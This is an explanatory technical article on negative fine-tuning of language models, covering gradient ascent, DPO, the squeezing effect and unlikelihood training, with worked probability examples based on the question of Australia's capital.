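# Negative fine-tuning: training language models away from undesired outputs, and why it is rare

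## What negative fine-tuning is and where it is used

Negative fine-tuning trains a language model on outputs it should not produce, such as false claims or passages of copyrighted text, to make them less likely. Ordinary fine-tuning also starts with a working model, but trains it on good answers to make similar answers more likely. Negative fine-tuning is appealing because developers constantly collect bad answers from tests and users' complaints, and often have no good answer to pair with them.

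*Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), divides the usual training of a language model into three stages. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues with a smaller set of instructions and correct responses. Preference alignment then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label (usually from a person) that marks one as accepted and the other as rejected. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) points out that the model sees negative examples only in this last stage. Pretraining text also contains many errors, but the model is trained to predict them like any other text.

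### One step of supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary that might come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats.

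This example uses the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and assumes a vocabulary of only four tokens to keep the arithmetic simple. The logits and starting probabilities below come from a four-word example in Jurafsky and Martin, with city names in place of the original words.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Probability after one step on "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
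| Canberra | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Perth | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The model gives a wrong answer the highest probability. The correct answer, "Canberra", has a probability of 0.33, so its log-probability is the natural logarithm of 0.33, or −1.11. Supervised fine-tuning on "Canberra" reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative of this log-probability, 1.11. The loss would be zero if the model gave "Canberra" a probability of one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

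Training then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the model's weights (the numbers inside the network, often billions of them) a small way in the opposite direction. Each logit moves in proportion to its target minus its probability, where the target is 1 for the answer in the training data and 0 for every other token. With a step size of 1, the logit for "Canberra" goes up by 0.67 and the logit for "Sydney" goes down by 0.44. Applying the softmax to the new logits gives the last column of the table.

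Training a model on a good answer also makes bad answers to the same question less likely. It is less certain how far this effect carries over to other questions. After Hamdan and Yuret fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on correct answers to grade-school science questions, it assigned almost as much probability as before to plausible wrong answers to new questions.

Unlike the toy step, a real training step changes weights that all prompts share, so a change made for one question also affects others. Real steps are also far smaller. The developers of the OLMo 2 models used a peak learning rate of 0.00001 in supervised fine-tuning, against 0.0003 in pretraining, according to RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter in an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chapter explains that both stages use the same loss function, but in fine-tuning developers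 mask the prompt by leaving its tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to produce responses rather than predict users' questions.

### Four uses for a wrong answer

Suppose now that the model has answered "Sydney" and a developer has kept a record of it. Four things are open to the developer.

| Use of "Sydney" | Data needed | Direct effect on "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it (weight 0) | A flag on the answer, and other answers to train on | None |
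| Lower it outright (weight −1) | The prompt and "Sydney" | Becomes less likely |
| Rank it below "Canberra" | The prompt, both answers, and which is better | Loses ground to "Canberra" |
| Train on it under a label | The prompt, "Sydney", and a label such as "Wrong answer:" | Becomes more likely after the label |

The training software multiplies the loss on each message by the weight shown in the table. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, the guide to a service that the company is winding down, allows weights of 0 and 1. In its sample data, a user asks a sarcastic assistant called Marv for the capital of France. Marv replies "Paris" at weight 0, the user asks for more sarcasm, and Marv's snide second reply has weight 1. The first reply stays in the conversation as context but adds nothing to the update. "Paris" is correct, but weight 0 does not mark a message as right or wrong. Training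 on "Sydney" at weight 0 would likewise give the model no information about that answer, though its probability may still drift up or down as other examples change the shared parameters.

The effect of a weight of 0 is easy to misunderstand. In *What does the "weight" parameter do when fine-tuning*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user wanted a bot that could recover from its own mistakes. The user proposed a training conversation in which the assistant names Los Angeles as the capital of the United States, in a message with weight 0, and then corrects itself. The user asked whether this would work or would train the model to answer incorrectly. It would make the model more likely to correct the mistake once it is already in the conversation, but would not change how likely the model is to give "Los Angeles" as its first answer.

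A weight of −1 makes the answer less likely, because reversing the sign of the loss reverses every movement in the training step. In the four-token example, one such step lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 0.44 to 0.26. Supervised fine-tuning with the sign reversed is called gradient ascent. In another thread on the forum, *Fine-tuning with negative samples, possible?*, one participant proposed this but believed that the service did not allow it, and another doubted that a negative weight would have any meaning. A small positive weight still makes a bad answer more likely, only more slowly. The documentation of Fireworks AI, a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, suggests a weight of 0.3 for examples that may contain noise.

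Directly lowering the probability of a bad answer needs the least data of any method that uses the answer. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) write the basic objective as the average log-probability of the bad outputs, which training minimises, and identify two defects. First, the objective has no lower bound. Each tenfold drop in the probability of "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, such as from 0.01 to 0.001, lowers the log-probability by 2.3, however small the probability already is. Second, the objective has no target. The data never mentions Canberra, so a model that switches from "Sydney" to "Melbourne" meets the objective just as well. Some losses, including the unlikelihood loss and negative preference optimization (NPO), use the same kind of data but weaken the push as the bad output becomes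 rare.

Ranking gives the model a better answer to move toward, which a negative example alone does not. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the most common preference loss that needs no separate reward model, takes a prompt with a preferred and a non-preferred answer and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In the sample pair in OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide, the non-preferred answer is that San Francisco is not particularly cold today. This is not wrong on the guide's facts, but it is less informative than the preferred answer, which gives the day's temperatures. Training against the non-preferred answer alone would push the model away from an acceptable statement, whereas a ranking records only that a better one exists. Ranking requires someone to supply the second answer, which is easy when the question asks for a capital city, but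 improving a flawed legal memo may take an expert an afternoon, unless the developer samples several memos from the model and has someone pick the better one. OpenAI's guide also recommends a round of supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers before DPO begins.

Labelling instead puts a marker in front of the bad answer and trains on it as an ordinary target. The developer hopes that this makes "Sydney" more likely only after the marker, and leaves the marker out when the model is in use. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), two papers on training models to reason, both list such markers among the existing ways to fine-tune on wrong solutions. Both also list rewriting, in which a stronger model corrects the wrong solution so that no bad target remains.

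One result suggests that a marker may not keep the two cases apart. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports an experiment in which models were trained on insecure code inside warnings not to use it. They wrote vulnerable code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after training on the code without warnings and 16.7% at baseline. The difference between the two trained groups was not statistically significant. Every output of the warning-trained models also contained the warning format, so they had learned to reproduce the warning and the bad code together.

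Hamdan and Yuret trained one set of added weights for Mistral-7B on correct answers and another on wrong answers, both with the ordinary supervised loss. They scored each candidate answer by subtracting its log-probability under the second model from its log-probability under the first. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy was 60% for the original model, 66% after ordinary fine-tuning and 81% with the subtraction. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 raised accuracy by nearly 15 points. The two models cannot easily generate text together, so the gain applies only to choosing among given answers, but it is good evidence that wrong answers are useful to a developer.

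The phrase "training on negative examples" is now used both for training that makes the examples more likely and for training that makes them less likely. In these experiments, the insecure code and the wrong science answers were targets, so training made them more likely. The narrower term *negative update* means a training step, or part of one, that lowers the log-probability of a chosen output. Of the four uses, only the outright push and the ranking involve one.

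### On-policy data, the reference model and the KL penalty

The effect of a negative update depends partly on where the bad answer came from. An answer is on-policy if the model in training has just produced it, and off-policy if it comes from a fixed dataset or another model. RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* notes that people use the term more loosely in preference training, where data also counts as on-policy if it comes from the version of the model that training started from. If the model itself answered "Sydney", it gave that answer some probability, which the update can lower, but it might hardly ever give an off-policy bad answer.

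The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before the current stage of training. A KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. It is usually the average, over the trained model's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty is used because the earlier model is strong and general, and training too hard on a single reward can make it worse at everything the reward does not measure.

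### A common ingredient and a rare stage

Wang and colleagues call a training objective "composite" if it makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, and they include DPO and the main reinforcement learning methods in this category. DPO's update on each pair of answers has two equally weighted terms, one that makes the preferred answer more likely and one that makes the other less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and each answer becomes more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its score relative to a baseline. In some methods the baseline is the average score of several answers to the same prompt, so whenever the scores differ, at least one answer is below average and the update makes it less likely. Negative updates are therefore routine in both kinds of training.

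The established use of a training stage made up only of negative updates is machine unlearning, which attempts to remove particular knowledge or text from a trained model. One unlearning run by Wang and colleagues, for example, used 200 examples to forget and 70 update steps on Llama models of one and three billion parameters. Outside unlearning, such a stage is hard to find. In their surveys of earlier work, *Learning from Mistakes* and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* mention rewriting and markers as fine-tuning methods, and the latter also mentions training on unaltered wrong solutions, but neither mentions fine-tuning a model directly away from wrong outputs. Wang and colleagues likewise describe negative learning as more common inside preference and reward objectives, though they give no count.

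How well DPO works may be a poor guide to how well an outright push away from undesired outputs works, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues took the answers that each model gave at the end of its training and measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether the negative part of the update made those answers more or less likely. With NPO alone, the negative updates moved the model towards its final answers at every checkpoint measured, even though no example contained a target. In two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, the negative part made the final answers less likely and the positive part made them more likely. DPO fell in between. On prompts from outside the training set, its negative part made the final answers less likely early in training, but later became the main part moving the model towards them. The models were small, and the study measured the direction of the updates, not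 quality.

The claim to test is that developers routinely lower the probability of bad answers as part of an objective that also raises the probability of good ones, but seldom train on bad answers alone except to make a model forget something. So far the evidence for this is how researchers describe their field, which is weaker than a survey of what developers do. A published training recipe with a separate stage that trains only on bad answers would count against the claim. Why such training is rare is another question. It may damage the model's other behavior, or developers may have better uses for the same data.

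## What happens to other outputs when one is pushed down

The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so a negative update that takes probability from one token must give it to others. The objective doesn't specify which ones; that depends on the softmax function, and the result is often unwelcome. If the unwanted token was already unlikely, the most likely token gains probability and nearly every other token loses it, including correct ones.

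### The gradient of a log-probability

Write z(i) for the logit of token i and p(i) for its probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax function gives the log-probability of a token y:

log p(y) = z(y) − log(sum of exp(z(j)) over all tokens j).

As z(y) increases, the first term rises at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of p(y), so the derivative of log p(y) with respect to z(y) is 1 − p(y). The logit of any other token i appears only in the second term, so the derivative with respect to that logit is −p(i).

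These derivatives give the rule for supervised fine-tuning, in which each logit moves in proportion to its target minus its probability. With a step size of 1, gradient ascent instead lowers the logit of y by 1 − p(y) and raises the logit of every other token i by p(i). Since the other probabilities add up to 1 − p(y), the increases add up to exactly the decrease in the logit of y, and each token's share of the increase is proportional to its current probability.

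Supervised fine-tuning slows down by itself because the push on the good answer, 1 − p(y), shrinks towards zero as the answer's probability approaches one. In gradient ascent, the push on an unwanted token grows as its probability falls, from 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.99 at 0.01 and almost exactly 1 at one in a million. The objective also has no lower bound, so the run ends only when the developer stops it.

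Minimizing a token's probability p(y) instead of its logarithm weakens the push when the token is already unlikely. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) derives the gradient of p(y) as p(y)(1 − p(y)) for the token's own logit and −p(y)p(i) for the logit of any other token i. Each term is multiplied by p(y), unlike with the logarithm, so at a probability of 0.01 the push is a hundred times weaker. The other tokens' shares of the increase stay the same, and the most likely alternative still receives the largest share.

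### An example with four tokens

This example uses the earlier question about the capital of Australia, but with a model that is more confident in its mistake. The model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.70, "Canberra" 0.20, "Melbourne" 0.09 and "Perth" 0.01. The table gives the probabilities after a single step of gradient ascent, with a step size of 1, on each of the three wrong answers.

| Next token | Before | After a push on "Perth" | After a push on "Melbourne" | After a push on "Sydney" |
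|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.829 | 0.595 |
| Canberra | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.144 | 0.280 |
| Melbourne | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.113 |
| Perth | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

The push on "Perth" lowers its logit by 0.99 and raises the logits of "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne" by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09. Softmax exponentiates each logit to get a score, so adding to a logit multiplies its score. The score of "Sydney" doubles, while those of "Canberra" and "Melbourne" grow by 22% and 9%. The total score grows by 76%, and after each score is divided by this larger total, only "Sydney" has a higher probability than before.

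The probability of "Sydney" rose by 0.103, although "Perth" had only 0.01 to lose. Most of the gain came from "Canberra", which lost 0.061, and "Melbourne", which lost 0.034. Penalising one wrong answer therefore made another more likely and cut the probability of the right answer, "Canberra", by 30%. Two more steps on "Perth" would raise "Sydney" to 0.949 and lower "Canberra" to 0.038.

Pushing down "Sydney" works much better. All three alternatives gain probability, and "Canberra" gains the most, but only because it was already the second most likely output. If "Melbourne" had been second, it would have gained the most from the same update.

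For small steps, a token other than the target gains probability if its own probability plus the target's is above the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, which is 0.54 here. When "Perth" is pushed down, "Canberra" loses because its probability and that of "Perth" add up to only 0.21. When "Sydney" is pushed down, every alternative gains because the probability of "Sydney" alone is 0.70. The sum of squares is close to one when a model is nearly certain of its next token and close to zero when the probabilities are evenly spread, so other tokens lose probability mainly when the model is confident.

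This model would answer "Melbourne" about once in eleven attempts, so the mistake could easily turn up in a sample of its own answers. Pushing "Melbourne" down still lowers the probability of "Canberra". On-policy data makes a negative update more likely to fall on a probable token, but does not guarantee it.

The same step also affects the targets themselves differently, lowering the log-probability of "Sydney" by 0.16 and that of "Perth" by 1.55. With a fixed step size, gradient ascent therefore lowers the log-probability of an answer the model hardly ever gave about ten times as fast as that of a confident mistake.

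### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this pattern the squeezing effect. They proved that in a simple classifier, a negative update always lowers the target's probability and always raises that of the most likely other class. In this classifier, the features of the input stay fixed and training changes only the last layer, which turns features into logits.

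They also describe three tendencies, without claiming that these always hold. Classes with high probability tend to gain and those with low probability tend to lose. The effect is stronger when the starting distribution has a sharp peak, and when the target was unlikely to begin with.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, offers an intuition. Gradient ascent uses both ways of reducing a token's probability at once. It lowers the token's own logit and enlarges the total by which the softmax function divides. Exponentials grow fastest where they are already large, so a given increase in a logit enlarges the total most when that logit is already the highest.

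Ren and Sutherland illustrated the theory by applying a single negative update to a 50-class classifier in each of three runs. In the first run, every class started with a probability of about 0.02, and the probability taken from the target spread evenly over the others. In the second, the classifier favoured classes 5 to 11, and the update targeted class 11, the most likely. Classes 6, 9 and 10 gained, while the unlikely classes barely changed. The third run started from the same probabilities as the second but targeted class 42, whose probability was about 0.00001. Class 11 gained sharply and all the other classes fell, even 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 classes, though Ren and Sutherland suspect that a larger effective step size caused part of this.

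A language model choosing its next token is much more like the second and third runs than the first, because its vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and only a few of them are plausible at most points in a sentence. The arithmetic also applies outside preference training. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) and *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derive the same proportional shares for negative updates in reinforcement learning.

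### Where the probability went in real models

To test the theory on language models, Ren and Sutherland took 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. Each example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and then off-policy DPO.

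Ren and Sutherland tracked how a model changed during fine-tuning, whereas most studies look at the finished model. They picked 500 of the training prompts and, every 25 updates, measured the probability the model assigned to a range of responses to each. These included the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, good answers to unrelated questions, and strings of random words.

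During supervised fine-tuning, the chosen responses became steadily more likely. During DPO, they became less likely, sometimes after a brief rise, even though half of every update pushed their probability up. This fall is known as likelihood displacement. The rejected responses fell faster, so the gap between the two kept widening, as DPO is designed to make it do. The rephrasings also became less likely, as did the random strings, which resembled neither response. The probability lost by all of these must have gone to responses that weren't measured.

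The theory predicts that the gains go to the tokens the model already rates most likely. To test this, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of whichever next token the model currently rated most likely at each position in the chosen responses. The average total for a response rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the training data). The log-probability of the chosen responses themselves had risen less during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90.

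These top-ranked tokens do not form a sensible answer when strung together, because the model predicted each one as a continuation of someone else's text. Probability moved to them, and their rise fits a known failure in which models repeat themselves. One sample output in Ren's thesis repeatedly thanks the user for "using me".

A second prediction is that squeezing gets worse with longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO, because the extra training makes the model's distribution more peaked and leaves rejected responses less likely. Ren and Sutherland compared zero, one and ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning and found that the probabilities of the tracked responses fell faster after longer training.

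Unlike pure gradient ascent, DPO scales both halves of its update by a factor that shrinks as the model learns to separate the chosen answer from the rejected one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, argues that this factor often doesn't shrink the update enough for "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already tells apart from the chosen ones.

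An independent test supports the diagnosis but shows that the severity of squeezing varies. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reproduced the classifier experiment and then ran DPO on four language models. For Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of rejected responses by 26.35, while that of the model's most likely tokens rose by 5.85. For LLaMA-7B, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by only 0.06 on the same data and rose by 1.13 on UltraFeedback. Size does not explain the difference, because for the similarly sized Qwen1.5-7B, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 6.24 on Anthropic-HH. The softmax function works the same way in all these models, so whether squeezing matters in practice depends on how peaked a model's predictions are and how unlikely the rejected responses were.

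None of these experiments used negative updates alone. In DPO, the push towards the chosen response counteracts some of the damage, so the results are indirect evidence about training only on bad examples.

### Training on the bad answers first

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. Counterintuitively, this makes the rejected responses more likely at first. DPO then pushes down outputs that are already probable, as in the "Sydney" column of the table, which does less harm to other outputs.

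The experiment used Qwen1.5-1.8B and 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH. One copy of the model went through two epochs of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the other went through two epochs on both the preferred and the rejected responses. Both copies then received identical DPO training and answered about 1,000 test questions. Two other language models judged which copy's answer was more helpful. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the copy trained on both kinds of response.

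| Epochs of DPO | Judge: GPT-3.5-Turbo | Judge: Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the extra training made the model slightly worse, as one would expect. After DPO, both judges rated it better, but by different margins, and 52% of about 1,000 comparisons is too close to an even split to count as a win. The comparison also left out degenerate answers, such as endless repetition. Both copies still produced some, but Ren and Sutherland found them less common with the remedy, so the win rates may understate its benefit.

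Mouiche and Bahi had less success with the same idea. On Pythia-410M, chosen responses fell by 12.20 with the extra training and 11.90 without it, so the training did not stop the fall that the theory was meant to explain. It did reduce the fall in unrelated responses from 27.55 to 20.27. The two studies measured different things on different models, and a model can give better answers even as the particular responses in its dataset become less likely.

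The method also has a drawback when the bad examples are dangerous, such as instructions for a weapon, because it first trains the model to produce them. Ren considers it generally safe when the rejected answer is only slightly worse than the chosen one, but warns against it when the rejected answer contains sensitive or inappropriate content, since the later DPO stage may not fully undo the earlier training. Ren suggests training on a variety of acceptable answers instead, or removing the sensitive parts beforehand.

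### From one token to a whole answer

The loss on an answer of several tokens is the sum of the losses on each token, so a penalty on "The capital of Australia is Sydney" applies to all six words, though only the last is wrong.

The size of each push depends on the model's confidence, not on which word is wrong. Suppose each word is one token and the model gives the words the probabilities below, each conditional on the question and the preceding words. The numbers are invented, except the 0.70 for "Sydney".

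| Word | Probability | Downward push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| capital | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| of | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Australia | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| is | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Sydney | 0.70 | 0.30 |

"Sydney" receives less than a quarter of the total push. The largest share goes to "The", a harmless first word that the model happened to be uncertain about. The more probability the model assigns to an error, the smaller the share of the push that error receives, at least at first.

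A model trained against "The capital of Australia is Sydney" can make that sentence less likely and still name the wrong city. For example, it might learn to avoid opening with "The" and answer "Australia's capital is Sydney" instead. Any reduction in the probabilities of the sentence's first five words also makes the correct answer less likely, because "The capital of Australia is Canberra" begins with the same words.

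Pairing the two sentences in a preference loss removes this problem. The first five words are identical and follow identical text, so the upward push from the good sentence cancels the downward push from the bad one. At the sixth word, the logit of "Canberra" rises, the logit of "Sydney" falls by the same amount, and the changes to all other logits cancel. If these two logits each move by 1, the probability of "Canberra" goes from 0.20 to 0.60 and that of "Sydney" from 0.70 to 0.29. "Melbourne" and "Perth" are not squeezed, and their probabilities rise by about a tenth of their previous values.

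Few pairs of real answers are perfectly matched. Ren gives the example of one response that begins "I think" and another that begins "I don't believe". The positive and negative pushes cancel fully only up to the first word that differs. After that word, the model is predicting from different preceding text, so each negative push has no positive push in the same context to offset it. Squeezing can therefore still occur in DPO, even though a perfectly matched pair would prevent it.

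Ren tested the explanation with a tiny model that predicts each token from the one before it, using a 16-token vocabulary and random sequences. Training on positive sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter, because each update raised the probability of a different token. The predictions became more peaked when Ren added an equal number of negative sequences and pushed them down as strongly as the positive ones were pushed up. The negative updates targeted different tokens but reinforced one another, because each favoured whichever token was already most likely.

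Penalising correct tokens is also a problem in reinforcement learning, where a wrong solution to a mathematics problem may contain many correct steps. Ren marks which tokens in a wrong response training should not penalise, and several later methods try to limit the penalty to the tokens that caused the error.

### How the change reaches other prompts

A negative update on one prompt also changes the model's outputs on other prompts, because they all share the same weights. This is easiest to follow when, as before, only the last layer changes. The earlier layers turn a prompt into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer combines these into a logit for each token. An update on one prompt then changes the logits on any other prompt in the same proportions, scaled by the dot product of the two prompts' features, which measures how much they overlap.

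Suppose a developer pushes "Sydney" down as the capital of Australia, and someone later asks which city has the famous opera house, where "Sydney" is the right answer. If the overlap between the two prompts is half of the first prompt's overlap with itself, each logit changes half as much on the second prompt as on the first. If the second prompt's probabilities start at 0.90 for "Sydney", 0.06 for "Melbourne", 0.03 for "Canberra" and 0.01 for "Perth", one step lowers the probability of "Sydney" to 0.88. This drop is small, but a training run has many steps, and gradient ascent does not weaken as they accumulate.

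Ren and Sutherland extend this to a whole network by splitting the effect of one update on some other text into three factors. The first is the push on the trained example, which for a single token is the vector of logit changes derived above. The second measures similarity by comparing how the weights affect the logits for the trained example and for the other text. The third converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, and depends on what the model currently predicts for the other text. The calculation is accurate for small steps. To draw conclusions about a whole training run, they also assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable, which they checked in their own experiments.

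Positive updates spread to other outputs in the same way, so leakage alone is not an argument against negative fine-tuning. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, training a network on an image of a 4 also made it more likely to classify a 9 as a 4. Ren and Sutherland found that supervised fine-tuning of a language model on a good answer to one question made the model more likely to give that answer to other questions, which they suggest may explain some fabricated answers.

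A positive update on a good answer mostly raises the probability of that answer and others like it, and in a varied dataset these local effects tend to stay separate. Ren argues that negative updates on unlikely answers instead add up. Each one slightly raises the answers the model already rates most likely and slightly lowers nearly all the others. Over thousands of examples, the combined effect can exceed the direct increase that a good answer gets from its own example. In line with this, Ren found that the model's most likely tokens also gained probability during DPO when random words followed the prompt, a context that appeared nowhere in the training data.

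A developer also cannot easily predict which outputs an update will affect, because responses can be similar inside the model without being similar in meaning. When Ren and Sutherland measured how training on one response changed the probability of others, responses written by ChatGPT strongly influenced one another regardless of topic. A developer who penalises a few hundred bad answers, all written by the same chatbot, may therefore make that chatbot's style less likely as well as its mistakes.

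## Losses that limit the push: unlikelihood training and its successors

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on outputs that the model has almost stopped producing. Unlikelihood training instead pushes in proportion to the bad token's probability, so the push fades as the token becomes rare. Later methods also try to control where the lost probability goes, or to choose which tokens in a bad answer to penalise. Each combines the penalty with training on good text or with a constraint that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

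### Unlikelihood training

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. Models of the time often did this under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. Given the start of a sentence about a song in several languages, one model listed a few languages and then wrote "Portuguese" over and over.

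Welleck and colleagues blamed the ordinary training loss, which raises the probability of the correct next word but gives little weight to which word ranks first. At every position in the training text, their token-level method adds a penalty for each word that appeared earlier in the passage, except the correct next word. Each penalty is −α log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that word and α is an adjustable weight. The method needs no labelled data, because the passage supplies both the correct word and the penalised ones.

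The derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p). As given earlier, the derivative of p is p(1 − p) with respect to the bad token's logit and −p × p(j) with respect to the logit of any other token j. By the chain rule, the derivatives of the loss with respect to these logits are p and −p × p(j)/(1 − p). A training step of size 1 therefore lowers the bad token's logit by p and raises each other logit by p × p(j)/(1 − p). These increases add up to p because p(j)/(1 − p) is token j's share of the probability not assigned to the bad token.

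The unlikelihood step is the gradient ascent step multiplied by p/(1 − p), so the two differ only in size. The unlikelihood step is 1/99 the size of the gradient ascent step when p is 0.01, equal to it at 0.5, and larger above 0.5. The table applies one step to the earlier model that gives a high probability to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia.

| Next token | Before | After a push on "Perth" | After a push on "Melbourne" | After a push on "Sydney" |
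|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.70 | 0.701 | 0.717 | 0.441 |
| Canberra | 0.20 | 0.199 | 0.195 | 0.405 |
| Melbourne | 0.09 | 0.090 | 0.079 | 0.141 |
| Perth | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.013 |

Gradient ascent on "Perth" raises the probability of "Sydney" to 0.803, while the unlikelihood step barely changes it. On "Sydney", a mistake the model does make, the unlikelihood step lowers the probability further than gradient ascent, which only reduces it to 0.595. The unlikelihood step still has a squeezing effect, since pushing down "Melbourne" slightly lowers the probability of the correct answer, but the effect is weak whenever the target is unlikely.

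Token-level training also pushes up the correct word at the same position. With α at 1, if the bad word's probability is above 0.5, the combined update pushes up every other word. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, criticised the method for this because some of those words are irrelevant to the sentence.

The sequence-level version trains on the model's own output. The model receives 50 words from an article and writes the next 100 by greedy decoding. Training then penalises each word that belongs to a repeated phrase. This generated text has no correct words to make more likely, so the update is purely negative. Welleck and colleagues used it for only about half of the 1,500 updates, and the other half were ordinary token-level training on real articles.

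They tested both versions on a model trained on Wikipedia articles. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that repeated an earlier one in the same continuation. Beam search is a decoding method that keeps several candidate continuations at once. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts real text, so lower is better.

| Training | Repeats, greedy | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
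|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Ordinary, then sequence-level | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The sequence-level version reduced repetition most, with almost no increase in perplexity. It also reduced repeats in OpenAI's existing GPT-2 model from 50.6% to 4.2%. With beam search, crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both versions to the ordinary one in 82% of comparisons. A fairer comparison is with the ordinary model using nucleus sampling, which reduces repetition by picking at random among the most likely words. Crowdworkers preferred the unlikelihood model in 59% of these comparisons, which was not statistically significant, although a small group of language researchers preferred it in 83%.

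Repetition is well suited to negative updates. When greedy decoding repeats a word, that word is the model's most likely next word, and lowering the probability of such a word does the least harm to the alternatives. A program can also find the repeated words exactly. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2020) extended the loss to chatbots that copied too much from the conversation, overused common words or contradicted themselves. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) combined the loss with reinforcement learning and reduced repetition further.

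### Confident tokens and the claim of exploding gradients

Two papers from 2026 warn that the unlikelihood gradient explodes when the model gives the bad token a high probability. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on correct solutions that had low probability under the model, and used unlikelihood to suppress wrong solutions that had high probability. They note that the gradient on every other logit contains the factor p/(1 − p), where p is the bad token's probability. This factor is 99 when p is 0.99 and grows without limit as p approaches one. The researchers conclude that these gradients are about 100 times their usual size and can destroy what the model has learned.

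The factor p/(1 − p) grows large as the bad token's probability p approaches one, but it multiplies the probabilities of the other tokens, which become very small. Suppose p is 0.99 and three other tokens have probabilities of 0.007, 0.002 and 0.001. The factor is 99, so with a step size of 1 their logits rise by 0.693, 0.198 and 0.099, which add up to 0.99. The increases always add up to p times the step size, so no logit can move by more than the step size. The loss value does grow without limit, from 4.6 at a probability of 0.99 to 13.8 at 0.999999, but training follows the gradient. The gradient can fail only through numerical error, when the software rounds p to exactly one and has to divide by zero. Setting a small minimum value for 1 − p prevents this.

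In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) also write of gradient explosions, but their appendix derives a gradient on the bad token's logit that is proportional to the token's probability p and therefore bounded. The appendix makes a milder, sound criticism that unlikelihood pushes hardest on the tokens the model is most confident about, which in long reasoning are mostly punctuation and fixed phrases.

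In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with the word probabilities used earlier, unlikelihood training pushes hardest on three correct words: "of" (0.98), "is" (0.97) and "Australia" (0.95). "Sydney", the only wrong word, receives a push of 0.70. The total push is 3.6 times as large as under gradient ascent, but the share that falls on "Sydney" drops from 23% to 15%.

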